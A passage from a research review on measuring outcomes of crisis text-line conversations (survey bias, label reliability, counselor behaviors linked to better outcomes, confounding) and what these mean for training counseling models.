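| Those who reached closure were as satisfied as those who answered, and those who disengaged were no more satisfied than that | 63% to 87% |
| They were exactly as satisfied as those who answered | 87% |

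The 63% (0.72 × 0.87) comes from assuming that everyone who answered the survey had reached closure, that 87% of all closed conversations satisfied the texter, and that no disengaged texter was satisfied. These assumptions are reasonable but untested. People who leave in frustration seem unlikely to fill in a survey, but someone who feels much better may also put the phone down and go to sleep.

Gould and colleagues tried to correct for non-response in their 2022 survey, which 22.5% of eligible texters answered. They gave more weight to respondents who resembled those who didn't answer on 237 recorded variables, such as the time of day, the length of the conversation and the words in the messages. The weighting hardly changed their estimates of what the respondents were like, so they dropped it. This is reassuring about the recorded differences, but it can't rule out that, of two people with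 similar transcripts, the one who felt worse didn't answer.

Zhang and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how often a counselor's texters answered the survey and how positive their answers were (a rank correlation of 0.02, where 0 means no relationship). But if the same proportion of each counselor's unhappy texters skipped the survey, the correlation would still be near zero and the 87% would still be too high. The finding therefore supports comparisons between counselors more than it supports the overall satisfaction figure.

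Training depends more on how conversations' ratings compare than on how high the ratings are. An error that raised every conversation's chance of a good rating equally would not change their ranking. But the ranking can be wrong if a counselor's style affects which texters answer. Suppose a blunt counselor's unhappy texters all leave without responding, while a gentle counselor's unhappy texters stay and answer "no". The blunt counselor would then have better ratings, and a model trained on them would learn to be blunt.

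A service could reduce the uncertainty by following up more persistently with a random sample of the texters who did not respond, which would cost far less than doing so for all of them. If 60% of that sample eventually answered, the range for all texters would shrink from 71 points to about 28.

### One label is noisy, but averages are steadier

Even a truthful answer from one conversation is weak evidence of the counselor's skill, because a good counselor may do everything right for someone whose problems no conversation could ease that night. Averaging over many conversations cancels out some of this luck. Researchers can test how well this works by splitting each counselor's conversations into two sets and comparing the averages.

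Nguyen and colleagues compared each counselor's average 1-to-5 score on the first 25 even-numbered conversations with the average on the first 25 odd-numbered ones. The two sets alternate, so they cover the same period and the same level of experience. The averages had a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired averages from different counselors. So counselors differ in how their conversations tend to end, and the scores pick up some of that difference.

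The result also gives a rough idea of how little one conversation reveals. A standard formula in test theory, named after Spearman and Brown, links the reliability of a single score (r₁) to that of an average of k scores (rₖ):

rₖ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

When k is 25 and rₖ is 0.45, r₁ is about 0.03, so only about 3% of the variation in single scores is associated with who the counselor was. The same formula predicts a reliability of 0.62 for an average over 50 conversations and 0.80 for an average over 125. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes that a counselor's skill stays constant.

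The 97% outside the 3% figure includes real differences between texters and anything a counselor did unusually well or badly on a particular day, so it isn't all error. But training a model to learn good counseling from single labels will still take a great many conversations, because the pattern is faint compared with the other influences on the labels.

Even a counselor's average success rate can be misleading if it is based on few conversations. Althoff and colleagues compared the 40 most successful and 40 least successful of 113 counselors who each had more than 15 rated conversations. If a counselor's true success rate is 65%, chance could easily produce an observed rate from 42% to 88% over 16 conversations. The success rates in their two groups ran from 42.1% to 85.5%. Many counselors probably had far more than 16 ratings, but some are likely to have landed in the top or bottom group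 by luck.

A score can be steady and still measure the wrong thing. A counselor who always coaxes a warm thank-you out of people before they leave would score high in both sets of conversations, whether or not those people felt any better.

### Politeness, natural recovery and uneven answers

Texters often thank a volunteer who has spent 45 minutes with them, and this affects several labels. Nguyen and colleagues treated gratitude and relief near the end as clear signs of success, but only relief is directly about the texter's state. Politeness may also explain part of the high approval in surveys. For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 adults who had phoned the US national suicide hotline while suicidal, and 97.7% told the interviewer that the call had helped. In an earlier automated survey of suicidal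 people who used the hotline's online chat, about two-thirds found it helpful. The researchers list the different ways of collecting answers and differences between the people surveyed as possible reasons for the gap. An automated, anonymous question is probably a safer source for a label than an interview, and a specific question about suicidal feelings is less likely to draw a merely polite answer than a general one about helpfulness.

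Before-and-after scores have a different weakness. People contact a crisis service when they feel unusually bad, and an unusually bad moment tends to pass. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In its simplest form, someone's expected later score without any help is

usual score + ρ × (score now − usual score)

where ρ is the correlation between scores taken at the two times. Suppose a person's distress is usually 5 out of 10 and has reached 9 when they text. If ρ is 0.5, their expected score later is 7, even if no counselor ever replies. A label that counts any drop as an improvement would credit the conversation with those two points.

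The ideal remedy is to compare texters with similar people who received no help, but a crisis service can hardly withhold help on purpose. A partial remedy is to predict each texter's final score from their starting score and use the difference between the actual and predicted scores as the label. If the predicted final score for a texter who starts at 9 is 7, then ending at 7 counts as average rather than as a success. This makes comparisons between conversations fairer, including those with texters who start near the best possible score and have little room to improve, but it can't show how much texters benefit overall.

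Answers also differ between groups. In the 2022 survey, younger texters were more likely to find the conversation helpful, and Hispanic texters gave more favorable feedback than others. Black texters were slightly more likely than white texters to end up feeling more overwhelmed or suicidal, even though they rated the conversation just as helpful. Texters with more severe symptoms of depression, anxiety or isolation reported worse outcomes. In the 2025 interviews, 43% of Asian callers said the call had helped a lot, compared with about 70% or more in the other groups, but there were only 21 Asian callers.

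These gaps might reflect worse service, harder problems or different habits in answering surveys, and we can't tell which from the survey answers alone. A model trained on the raw labels could learn that whatever counselors write to 13-year-olds works well, just because 13-year-olds give higher ratings. Comparing texters only with others in the same group would prevent this, but it would also hide any worse service that a group receives.

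Finding out which groups skip the survey is even harder. Crisis Text Line gets its demographic data from the same optional survey, so it has no direct record of the age, race or gender of most people who skip it. Among those who gave their gender in 2022, 77% were female and 13% male. These figures alone don't show whether few men text the service or few men answer the survey. The correction with 237 variables couldn't settle this either, because it relied on counselors' reports, technical records and the wording of messages.

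### Whether feeling better predicts later safety

A crisis conversation is meant to keep someone safe after it ends, but all the labels above are measured at or shortly after the last message. Evidence about the following days and weeks comes mainly from telephone callers. In the 2025 study, interviewers reached people an average of 13 days after the call. Nearly everyone said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves, but 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts again since the call.

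Almost all callers said that the call had helped, so their answers cannot predict much. Only ten said that it had made no difference or had made things worse, while 177 had suicidal thoughts afterwards. So more than nine in ten of the people whose thoughts returned had said that the call helped. Suicidal thoughts returned in 51.6% of callers who had been extremely likely to act on them at the time of the call and in 27.9% of those who had not been at all likely to, but ratings of helpfulness hardly differed with risk.

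A question about suicidal intent does better than a more general one. In a 2007 study of callers, reviewed by Gould and colleagues, intent to die at the end of the call was the strongest independent predictor of suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts two to three weeks later. This is the best available reason to think that a label collected at the end of a call can carry information about safety, if it measures suicidal intent. Callers' hopelessness and psychological pain continued to fall in the weeks after the call, but their intent to die did not.

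Someone whose suicidal thoughts return may still be safer than before because they now know whom to call. In the 2025 interviews, callers who had made a plan for future crises were more likely to answer "a lot" when asked how much the call had stopped them from killing themselves (73.4%, against 57.1% of those without a plan), yet suicidal thoughts returned about as often in both groups. A label based only on feelings or thoughts would miss this kind of benefit.

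The telephone results may not carry over to texting, where people are often younger and can leave more easily. The study also excluded calls that needed emergency services, and 900 of the 1,169 callers whom counselors approached agreed to be contacted. The scoping review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found only seven studies on the effects of text-based crisis intervention, from three regions. A service that has texters' phone numbers could ask a random sample for permission to contact them a week later, then check which of the labels recorded at the end of the conversation best predicts how they are doing. Developers could then use that label across the whole archive, including the millions of conversations that nobody followed up.

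## Finding which counselor behaviors go with better outcomes

Once conversations have outcome labels, researchers can look for what counselors do more often when conversations go well. Some compare successful counselors with less successful ones. Others train a model to predict the outcome and then check which messages influenced the prediction, or measure how the texter's mood changes after each reply. The results suggest what a model trained on outcomes would learn to do, and how much of the outcome a transcript can explain. Some of these links between behavior and outcome probably aren't causal.

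### Comparing replies to nearly identical messages

Althoff and colleagues compared the 40 most and 40 least successful counselors, rather than single conversations, to find habits that work across subjects. They first checked whether the successful group had easier work. Both groups took the conversation at the top of the queue about 60% of the time, worked similar shifts, handled about two conversations at once and dealt with a similar mix of subjects. The successful counselors also did better on every subject, so they weren't just specialists in one kind of problem.

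The researchers then looked at how the two groups replied to nearly identical messages. They took the first long message from each texter, which usually explains why the person is writing, and turned it into a list of numbers, one for each pair of neighboring words. A pair gets a high number if it appears often in that message but rarely in others. The similarity of two messages a and b is then

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

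This similarity score is 1 if the messages use the same word pairs in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. Althoff and colleagues kept only messages with at least ten close matches, leaving 4,829 of the 12,770 messages, in 589 groups. The counselors' next replies differed in several ways.

| Reply to the texter's first long message | More successful counselors | Less successful counselors |
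|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 15.8 | 11.8 |
| Contains a check question | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Asks about suicidal thoughts | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Thanks the texter for reaching out | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Contains a hedge such as "maybe" | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| Similarity to the texter's message | 11.9% | 14.8% |

A check question, despite its name, is usually a statement such as "that sounds like...", which shows understanding without giving an opinion or advice. Successful counselors used check questions in about one reply in eight, three times as often as the others. The researchers found check questions by searching for set phrases, so they probably missed some with unusual wording.

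The matching was not perfect. Successful counselors received slightly longer opening messages (12.1 words against 10.7), and conversations with longer openings tend to go better anyway. This difference is small compared with the gap in check questions, but it suggests that the two groups' texters differed slightly.

Althoff and colleagues also divided conversations into fifths and, for each fifth, compared the words counselors used in conversations that ended well with those they used in conversations that ended badly. The words were similar at first and then diverged, much more so for successful counselors. The researchers think these counselors notice when a conversation is going badly and change their approach. Another possibility is that successful counselors fail mainly with unusually difficult texters, whose problems require different words.

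### Personal and canned replies

The successful counselors' replies were also less standardized. Althoff and colleagues compared each reply with others in the data and found fewer similar ones for the successful counselors. These counselors used familiar techniques, such as check questions and thanks, but fitted the wording to the person.

Zhang, Filbin and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Your Voice*, studied the same quality over a counselor's first 120 conversations on Crisis Text Line. They trained a simple language model on half of a counselor's conversations from a given period and measured how well it predicted the words in the other half:

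H = −(1/n) × Σ log P(word)

Here n is the number of words in the sample and P(word) is the probability the model gives to each word. A counselor who writes much the same thing to everyone is easy to predict and gets a low H. Among experienced counselors, the third with the most varied language had 89% of their conversations rated helpful by texters, compared with 86% for the third with the least varied. The difference is small, but it means about a fifth fewer unhelpful ratings.

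Counselors who used more varied language in their 40th to 80th conversations got better ratings in their 80th to 120th. The researchers measured language and ratings in different conversations because easy texters might both leave a counselor more room to improvise and give better ratings. The link therefore can't be explained by the same easy conversations raising both numbers. Most counselors (58%) used more varied language as they gained experience, and they gradually dropped phrases from the training material.

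A later study had a similar result. *Crisis counselor language and perceived genuine concern in crisis conversations* (Buda, Tripodi and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 404,017 conversations in which texters rated whether the counselor was genuinely concerned for their well-being. Counselors who sent more near-copies of the 500 most common counselor messages got lower ratings. Young adults interviewed for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* also complained about conversations that felt robotic or not tailored enough to them.

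Texters' ratings of genuine concern are about the counselor rather than their own state. But in Gould and colleagues' 2022 survey, texters who rated concern higher also reported a greater fall in suicidal feeling.

### Listening and moving forward

Counselors are supposed to understand the problem before they help solve it, so researchers have also studied how they divide their time. Althoff and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each message comes from one of several unseen stages and that each stage has its own typical vocabulary. The probability of a whole conversation and a particular sequence of stages is

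P(messages, stages) = product over all messages of [P(stage | previous stage) × product over its words of P(word | stage, sender)]

The researchers allowed the model only to stay in a stage or move to the next one, and they didn't specify what the stages were. With five stages, training produced vocabularies that matched introductions, presenting the problem, exploring it, solving it and wrapping up. Typical counselor words in the fourth stage included "hobbies", "distract" and "music".

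They then found the most probable sequence of stages for each conversation and counted the messages in each stage. To make the comparison fair, they used only conversations of 40 to 60 messages and gave good and bad endings equal weight. Successful counselors got through the second stage faster and spent more of the conversation on problem solving.

Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil measured something similar in single sentences. If a counselor asks whether the texter has confided in anyone, the next message will probably mention a friend or a sister, but the question could have followed almost anything. "Sounds frustrating" is the reverse, because it normally follows a description of something frustrating but can lead anywhere. For each phrase, the researchers collected the texter messages that came just before and just after it. They turned these messages into vectors and calculated how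 widely each set was spread around its center. The phrase's orientation is

Ω = spread of the messages before − spread of the messages after

If the messages before a phrase have a spread of 0.8 and those after it have a spread of 0.6, Ω is +0.2, which means the phrase moves the conversation forward. A negative Ω means the phrase looks back at what the texter has said. A sentence's score is a weighted average over its phrases. The researchers recorded both the lowest and the highest sentence score in each message because about a third of counselor messages contain one sentence that looks back and another that moves the conversation forward.

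To check the method, one of the researchers labeled 400 sentences by hand. Sentences that reflected the texter's feelings or praised the texter mostly looked back, while those about problem solving moved forward and requests for more detail fell in between. The method doesn't need these labels, so a service could apply it to millions of messages.

Texters gave better ratings when counselors looked back more. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil confirmed this with 1,495 experienced counselors, measuring each counselor's habits in every other conversation and their ratings in the rest. The counselors who looked back most had a higher share of helpful ratings, by 0.30 standard deviations. A randomly chosen counselor from this group would have better ratings than one from the comparison group about 58% of the time. Avoiding pushes forward mattered less (0.13 standard deviations) and had a drawback,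 since counselors who seldom moved conversations forward tended to have longer ones.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that successful counselors reach problem solving sooner. Part of the conflict may come from the measures, since a counselor can reach problem solving early and still respond warmly to each of the texter's ideas, and good listening at the start may make the problem clear sooner. The labels also differ. Althoff and colleagues used whether texters felt better, while the later study used whether they found the conversation helpful. People may like being listened to and also feel better after making a plan. If so, a model trained on whether texters felt better would learn to move on sooner than one trained on helpfulness ratings, which would learn to listen more. Nobody has tested this by running both analyses on the same conversations with both labels.

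The later study's analysis of ratings also excluded conversations with a suicide risk assessment. The study's advice to look back may therefore not apply to the texters in the most danger, whom counselors are trained to question directly from the start.

*How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises* (Cox, Wojcik and colleagues, 2021) links the outcomes of online crisis chats to how the counselor's style changed during the session. Earlier research had linked outcomes to active listening and collaborative problem solving, but it assigned a single style to the whole session. That method would not distinguish a counselor who listens for twenty minutes and then helps make a plan from one who does these things in the opposite order.

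### Changes in what texters write about

Althoff and colleagues also tracked changes in texters' language by comparing their use of words about the past and the future, pronouns for themselves ("I", "me") and for others ("she", "they"), and positive and negative words. Texters who wrote more about the future and other people, and whose language became more positive, were more likely to say afterwards that they felt better.

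Counselors might be able to encourage this. The researchers measured how much a texter follows the counselor's lead with

C = P(texter uses a type of word | counselor just used it) − P(texter uses it)

For the types of words studied, texters were about 4–5% more likely to use one if the counselor had just done so. The effect is small, and a texter can mention the future without feeling hopeful about it. Texters who are already recovering may also find it easier to write about the future. Positive words are hard to interpret near the end of a conversation, because even texters who felt no better thanked the counselor then.

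### How well a transcript predicts the outcome

Even real differences between groups of counselors can be poor predictors of how a single conversation will end. Althoff and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. They used 3,619 conversations that hadn't made the texter feel better and an equal number that had, all more than 30 messages long. They gave the model only the first 80% of each conversation so that it couldn't use the goodbyes to predict the outcome.

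| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| Hedges, check questions and similarity to the texter's last message | 0.553 |
| All the researchers' measures of counselor behavior | 0.606 |
| The same measures plus the counselor's words and word pairs | 0.652 |
| All of the above plus the texter's words and word pairs | 0.708 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen successful conversation higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.652 means the model ranks about 65 of every 100 such pairs correctly, and 0.708 means about 71.

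Even the 0.652 partly reflects the subject of the conversation as well as the counselor's skill. A counselor's words reveal the subject, and texters feel better more often after conversations about family than after those about suicide. A model that saw only the counselor's words and word pairs scored 0.638, higher than all the researchers' measures of behavior combined (0.606). Much of what helps with prediction is therefore in wording that doesn't correspond to any behavior named in the studies.

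Using only the counselor's messages from the whole conversation, the model scored 0.716, largely because counselors write things like "I'm glad you feel better" at the end. Counselors write such messages after the person has improved, so the messages don't explain the improvement. High accuracy that depends on the last few messages is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned useful counselor behavior.

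Salmi and colleagues built a more powerful predictor for 113, the Dutch service. Their conversations averaged 65 messages, too long for the language model they used, so they worked in two steps. The language model first turned each message into a vector. A second, smaller model gave each message a score aᵢ for importance and combined the vectors vᵢ into a weighted average:

summary = Σ wᵢ × vᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ)

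The researchers averaged the counselor's and the texter's messages separately, using weights that add up to 1. The model's final layer used these averages to predict whether the texter's total questionnaire score would improve. Keeping the averages separate later let the researchers see which counselor messages had mattered to the prediction.

On 903 conversations not used in training, the model was right 68.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A test of this size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the model was not clearly better than a more complicated alternative that scored 67.2%. A model given only the beginning of each conversation scored 57.0%, and one given only the end scored 62.9%, so the ending was again more informative.

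Buda and colleagues predicted whether texters would find the counselor genuinely concerned, and reached a balanced accuracy of 66.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on positive and negative ratings. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because 86% of the ratings were positive, so a model could score 86% by always predicting a positive rating, without identifying any negative ones.

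Suppose a service used such a model to find conversations that had gone badly, and the model recognized good and bad conversations equally well. Out of 1,000 rated conversations, 140 would have poor ratings, and the model would flag about 93 of them. It would also flag about 291 of the 860 good ones, so roughly three in four flags would be wrong. That might be acceptable for choosing transcripts for a supervisor to read, but not for judging a counselor on a single conversation.

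The three studies used different labels and measures, so their results aren't directly comparable, but all of them leave much of the variation in outcomes unexplained. They used simple regressions or small language models, and current models might well find more in the same transcripts. No one knows how much more, because outcomes depend partly on things that are never written down.

### Which messages influenced the prediction

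A predictor that is right two-thirds of the time can still suggest which counselor behaviors go with better outcomes. Buda and colleagues gave their models 140 features and used a method that drops features that add little, leaving 80. They then calculated an odds ratio for each remaining feature, which shows how the odds of a good rating change when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

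Affirmations, such as telling texters they should be proud of something they did, had an odds ratio of 1.10, which would mean a rise from the average of 86% good ratings to about 87%. A more positive average tone had a ratio of 1.53, equivalent to a rise to about 90%. The ratio was 0.94 for canned messages and 0.93 for counselors mentioning their own experiences. Counselors who fell behind the texter's pace also got lower ratings.

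Positive tone has the largest of these effects but is among the hardest to interpret, because counselors tend to sound happier when the texter is already feeling better. Tone far from the texter's own also went with lower ratings (0.66), so the result is a poor reason to be constantly cheerful toward someone in despair.

Counselors who wrote more in total got better ratings, in line with the longer replies that Althoff and colleagues found. But counselors who wrote much more than the texter in each exchange got worse ratings (0.77). This may reflect the texter's behavior, since a counselor's share of the words rises when the texter sends only one or two at a time. *Applying Natural Language Processing to Understand Disengagement In Text-Based Crisis Interventions* (Rodriguez-Brazzarola, Tripodi and colleagues, 2026) reports that short messages from the texter and slow response times predict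 disengagement.

Salmi and colleagues looked for influential messages without deciding in advance what kinds to expect. They selected conversations that their model had classified correctly and confidently, with a predicted chance of improvement below 0.2 or above 0.8. They then measured the importance of each counselor message in two ways, by using the model's own weights and by removing each message in turn to see how much the prediction changed. A message counted as influential if its importance was at least one standard deviation above the average.

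Two clinical psychologists from the service labeled these messages. Both were trained in motivational interviewing, a counseling method that helps people find their own reasons for change. In conversations that improved, the counselor often praised the texter or showed involvement, for example by thinking through practical steps that suited the person's situation. Open questions and respect for the texter's choices also appeared, but less often.

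Among conversations that didn't improve, the most common influential messages came from those that ended early, usually with the counselor sending the texter elsewhere. Others were apologies for slow replies on a busy shift, or canned lists of coping methods and websites. In their abstract, Salmi and colleagues link the early endings to texters in unsafe situations, but their detailed results cover a broader group of texters, including one whom the counselor turned away because the service was only for people with suicidal thoughts.

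Sending someone in immediate danger to the emergency services may be right even if their score doesn't improve. Turning someone away because they have contacted the wrong service may also be necessary, but the counselor could do it more kindly. A model that learned only that referrals go with bad scores might avoid making them, even when someone's life depends on it.

Since the researchers chose only conversations that were easy for the model, we can learn little from the messages about the large group in the middle. It is also unclear whether the messages helped texters feel better or were sent because texters already did. Some influential messages were counselors' thanks for a compliment, which probably came after the texter felt better. Praise can have the same problem, because a counselor has more to praise once a texter has agreed to call a therapist. But the finding has some independent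 support. Cote and Mishara analyzed 112 transcripts from a Canadian service in *Effect of helping suicidal people using text messaging*. According to Salmi and colleagues, reinforcing a strength or a positive action predicted better scores there too.

### Changes in distress after each reply

The studies above mostly connect a counselor's behavior to one label at the end. If each texter message had its own distress score, researchers could see where in a conversation things got better. Tripodi, Buda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing effective de-escalation of crisis conversations using transformer-based models and trend statistics*, trained a small language model to score the emotion in a message from 0 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). They then tested whether the texter's scores x₁, x₂ and so on tended to rise, using the Mann-Kendall statistic:

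S = Σ sign(xⱼ − xᵢ), for every pair in which message j comes after message i

Each pair adds 1 if the later message is more positive and subtracts 1 if it is more negative. A texter who sends 12 messages produces 66 pairs. If there are no ties, the later message must be more positive in at least 48 of them for the upward trend to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The test is strict enough that a texter who felt much better only in the last two messages would fail it.

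The researchers applied it to conversations with texters at imminent risk of suicide. In 59,400 of these, the texter and counselor made a safety plan, and in 24,379 a supervisor decided that emergency services had to step in. Rising trends were more common in the conversations with a safety plan. Fewer than 1% of the conversations had a significant downward trend, and nearly all of those ended with emergency services stepping in. The scores therefore relate to something clinically important, although with so many conversations, even a modest difference would be statistically significant.

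Tripodi and colleagues tested the scoring model against human ratings of 385 Reddit posts, and it did better than several alternatives. They haven't yet tested it against human ratings of crisis messages. They plan to use it next to compare counselor behaviors.

Gong and colleagues have taken that step in their study of grief conversations, all with texters who identified as Black or African American. A language model gave each message one of 37 emotion labels, and a published word list supplied a value v from 0 to 1 for how pleasant each emotion is. Distress is d = 1 − v. The researchers then took every sequence of a texter message, a counselor reply and the next texter message, sorted the replies into eight strategies and calculated

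Δd = d(next texter message) − d(previous texter message)

A fall of more than 0.1 counted as de-escalation.

| Strategy | Share of counselor replies | Average change in distress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation and reassurance | 37.4% | Fall |
| Question | 24.3% | Small rise |
| Providing suggestions | 12.1% | Fall |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | 6.3% | Small rise |
| Reflection of feelings | 5.0% | Smaller fall |
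| Information | 3.5% | Largest fall, but uncertain |
| Self-disclosure | 0.6% | Too rare to judge |

The remaining 10.7% of replies fell into a mixed category. The rises in measured distress after questions and restatements don't mean that these replies are mistakes, because a person who accepts an invitation to say more about a death in the family will probably write something sad. A texter who receives information often writes "thank you", which the model may label as gratitude and so as very low distress. Rewarding a chatbot for lowering measured distress in the very next message would therefore teach it to give advice and avoid asking questions, including whether the texter is suicidal.

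The distress scores are rough. The language model matched the human label exactly for only 30% of messages when it could see the preceding conversation, as it did in the main analysis. Many of its errors hardly affect the scores, since "hopeless" and "worthlessness" have almost the same distress value, but others distort them. The label "self", which includes self-doubt, has a fairly pleasant value of 0.70 on the word list, so a texter who goes from feeling overwhelmed to doubting themselves appears to have calmed down considerably.

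The model also mislabeled some messages in African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans use. One texter wrote about feeling alone and having to hide it from the children, with only a son who understood. The model labeled the message "hopeful" because it mentioned being understood. Gong and colleagues think such errors are too rare to change their overall results, because a separate classifier identified only about 6% of the texts as African American Language. But a low average error rate is little help to a texter whose despair is labeled as hope, and training on these scores could make a chatbot respond worse to people who write this way.

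Gong and colleagues reduced the distress in each conversation to a curve of 20 points and grouped the curves by shape. They found five types, which they describe as early resolution, late recovery, late recovery from high distress, steady de-escalation from high distress, and unresolved high distress. Each type accounted for 19–22% of the conversations. A reward for steady improvement would undervalue the late recoveries, even when they ended just as well.

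Simulated conversations lacked this variety. When a single model wrote the whole conversation, 34% showed steady de-escalation from high distress, compared with 19% of real conversations. When two models played texter and counselor, 64% ended with high distress unresolved, partly because of the rule for when to stop. Simulated texters also moved directly from a negative to a positive emotion less often than real texters (10.3% of the time, compared with 14.9%). A counselor behavior that seems to work on simulated texters may therefore affect real people differently.

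### Where the studies agree and conflict

Agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Most of them used data from Crisis Text Line, whose counselors learned the same method, and several share authors. The Dutch and Canadian results on praise, and the Dutch results on canned text, are valuable because they come from services with different counselors and different labels.

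The best-supported advice is to write personally and acknowledge what the texter has done well. Questions and restatements are linked to better outcomes when researchers measure the whole conversation, but to small rises in distress when they measure right after the counselor uses them.

| Counselor behavior | Evidence that it goes with better outcomes | Conflicting evidence or complication |
|---|---|---|
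| Praising the texter's strengths or actions | Buda and colleagues; Salmi and colleagues; Gong and colleagues; Cote and Mishara | Praise may follow improvement |
| Writing personally instead of using canned text | Althoff and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues (2019); Buda and colleagues; Salmi and colleagues | Counselors may use more canned text on busy shifts |
| Showing understanding of what the texter said | Althoff and colleagues; Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil | Restatements precede small rises in distress in Gong and colleagues |
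| Asking questions, including about suicide | Althoff and colleagues, for suicide; Salmi and colleagues, for open questions | Questions precede small rises in distress in Gong and colleagues |
| Moving on to problem solving | Althoff and colleagues; Salmi and colleagues and Gong and colleagues, for practical suggestions | Texters rate counselors who look back as more helpful in Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil |
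| Writing longer replies | Althoff and colleagues; Buda and colleagues, for total words | Writing far more than the texter goes with lower ratings in Buda and colleagues |
| Replying promptly | Buda and colleagues; Salmi and colleagues; Rodriguez-Brazzarola and colleagues | Delays may reflect how busy the service is |
| Avoiding talk about oneself | Buda and colleagues | Too rare to judge in Gong and colleagues |

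## Separating a counselor's effect from the difficulty of the conversation

Counselors behave differently in easy conversations than in hard ones, and easy conversations tend to end better. A behavior can therefore appear mostly in conversations that end well without having improved the outcome. If a developer rewarded a model for copying that behavior, the model would learn a habit that doesn't help texters and might replace a useful one.

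### How a useless behavior can look helpful

Suppose a service has 100 easy conversations and 100 hard ones. The easy ones end well 90% of the time and the hard ones 50% of the time, whatever tone the counselor takes. Counselors find it more natural to be cheerful with someone who is already in better spirits, so they are cheerful in 70 of the easy conversations and 30 of the hard ones.

| Counselor's tone | Easy conversations that ended well | Hard conversations that ended well | All conversations that ended well |
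|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 63 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 78 of 100 |
| Not cheerful | 27 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 62 of 100 |

Cheerful conversations succeed 78% of the time and the others 62%, although tone has no effect. Difficulty produces the link between tone and outcome, which statisticians call confounding. A reward model trained on these 200 conversations would give cheerful replies higher scores, and a policy trained on those scores would learn to be cheerful with everyone. The gap would still be 16 points however many conversations were collected.

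The gap disappears if we compare only conversations of equal difficulty, but services don't record how difficult each one was. Researchers can instead match conversations on recorded information, such as the subject or the texter's first long message, as Althoff and colleagues did, but this removes only part of the gap. For example, if a measure of difficulty correctly classified 80% of the easy conversations and 80% of the hard ones, comparing conversations within each category would shrink the false gap only from 16 points to about 11.

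Confounding can also make help look harmful. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviews a study of older people in Hong Kong. Men who had used a telephone helpline died by suicide at a rate of 86.3 per 100,000, compared with 32.6 among older men in general. This is probably because people who call a helpline are already at higher risk.

### The effect of choosing one counselor over another

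In their 2020 study of conversational tendencies, Zhang and colleagues dealt with confounding by asking a fairly narrow question. If a service gave a conversation to counselor J instead of counselor K, who has different habits, how much better or worse would it be likely to turn out? They call the answer the allocation effect:

D(J, K) = E[Y | J's tendency] − E[Y | K's tendency]

Y is the outcome, for example 1 if the texter rates the conversation as helpful and 0 if not, and E is its expected value. A counselor's tendency is their average behavior over many conversations. If texters would rate 90% of conversations as helpful with J's tendency and 85% with K's, the allocation effect is 0.05, or five more helpful conversations in every hundred.

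The obvious estimate is J's past success rate minus K's. But J and K talked to different people, so the difference between their rates has two parts:

observed difference = (J with J's texters − K with J's texters) + (K with J's texters − K with K's texters)

The difference between J's and K's success rates combines the allocation effect with selection bias, which reflects only whose texters were easier. We can't separate the two from the success rates alone, because nobody has seen how K would have done with J's texters. On Crisis Text Line the bias could be substantial, because counselors choose their own shifts and texters differ by time of day. Suicidal thoughts came up in 28% of conversations at their morning peak and 22% in the afternoon, and conversations were more likely to reach closure at night. Two equally good counselors could have noticeably different closure rates just because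 one works nights.

To remove this bias, Zhang and colleagues compared two counselors only within shifts that both had worked. They defined a shift as a six-hour block on one day of the week within a three-month period, such as Wednesdays from midnight to 6 a.m. between January and March 2017. Within a shift, the service assigns texters to counselors more or less at random. Unlike matching conversations by subject, random assignment also evens out differences that nobody recorded, such as how desperate a texter felt before writing the first message.

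A second bias arises because texters affect both what counselors say and how the conversation is rated. Counselors say "you're welcome" after someone thanks them, so those who say it often may have had more grateful texters, who also tend to give better ratings. Comparing counselors within a shift doesn't solve this, since some will get more grateful texters than others by chance.

The solution is to measure counselors' behavior and their outcomes in separate conversations. Zhang and colleagues took each counselor's behavior from the even-numbered conversations and the outcomes from the odd-numbered ones. A grateful texter in conversation 12 may make the counselor sound cheerful there, but doesn't affect how a different texter rates conversation 13. If counselors who sound more cheerful in the even-numbered conversations still get better ratings in the odd-numbered ones, the likely reason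 is something lasting about the counselor. Some earlier studies looked only at the start of each conversation, when counselors have had little to react to. That reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and it leaves out anything counselors do later.

Both corrections are necessary. A counselor who always works nights will have night-time texters in both the even and the odd conversations, so splitting the conversations doesn't remove the effect of shifts. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between counselors' average scores in the two sets. They attribute it to the counselors because texters are randomly assigned, but part of it could come from the hours each counselor usually works.

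### Which habits still matter after the corrections

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 4,861 Crisis Text Line counselors who had each held at least 80 conversations. These counselors made up 34% of all counselors but had handled 83% of the service's conversations. The researchers used each counselor's first 80 conversations, nearly 389,000 in total.

They measured six simple habits, including how long a counselor's conversations and messages were, how quickly the counselor wrote, how positive the wording was and how closely it echoed the texter's. To see whether a habit went with success, they took pairs of counselors and checked whether the one with more of the habit also had better outcomes. The result is a statistic called Kendall's tau:

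τ = share of pairs in which the two rankings agree − share in which they disagree

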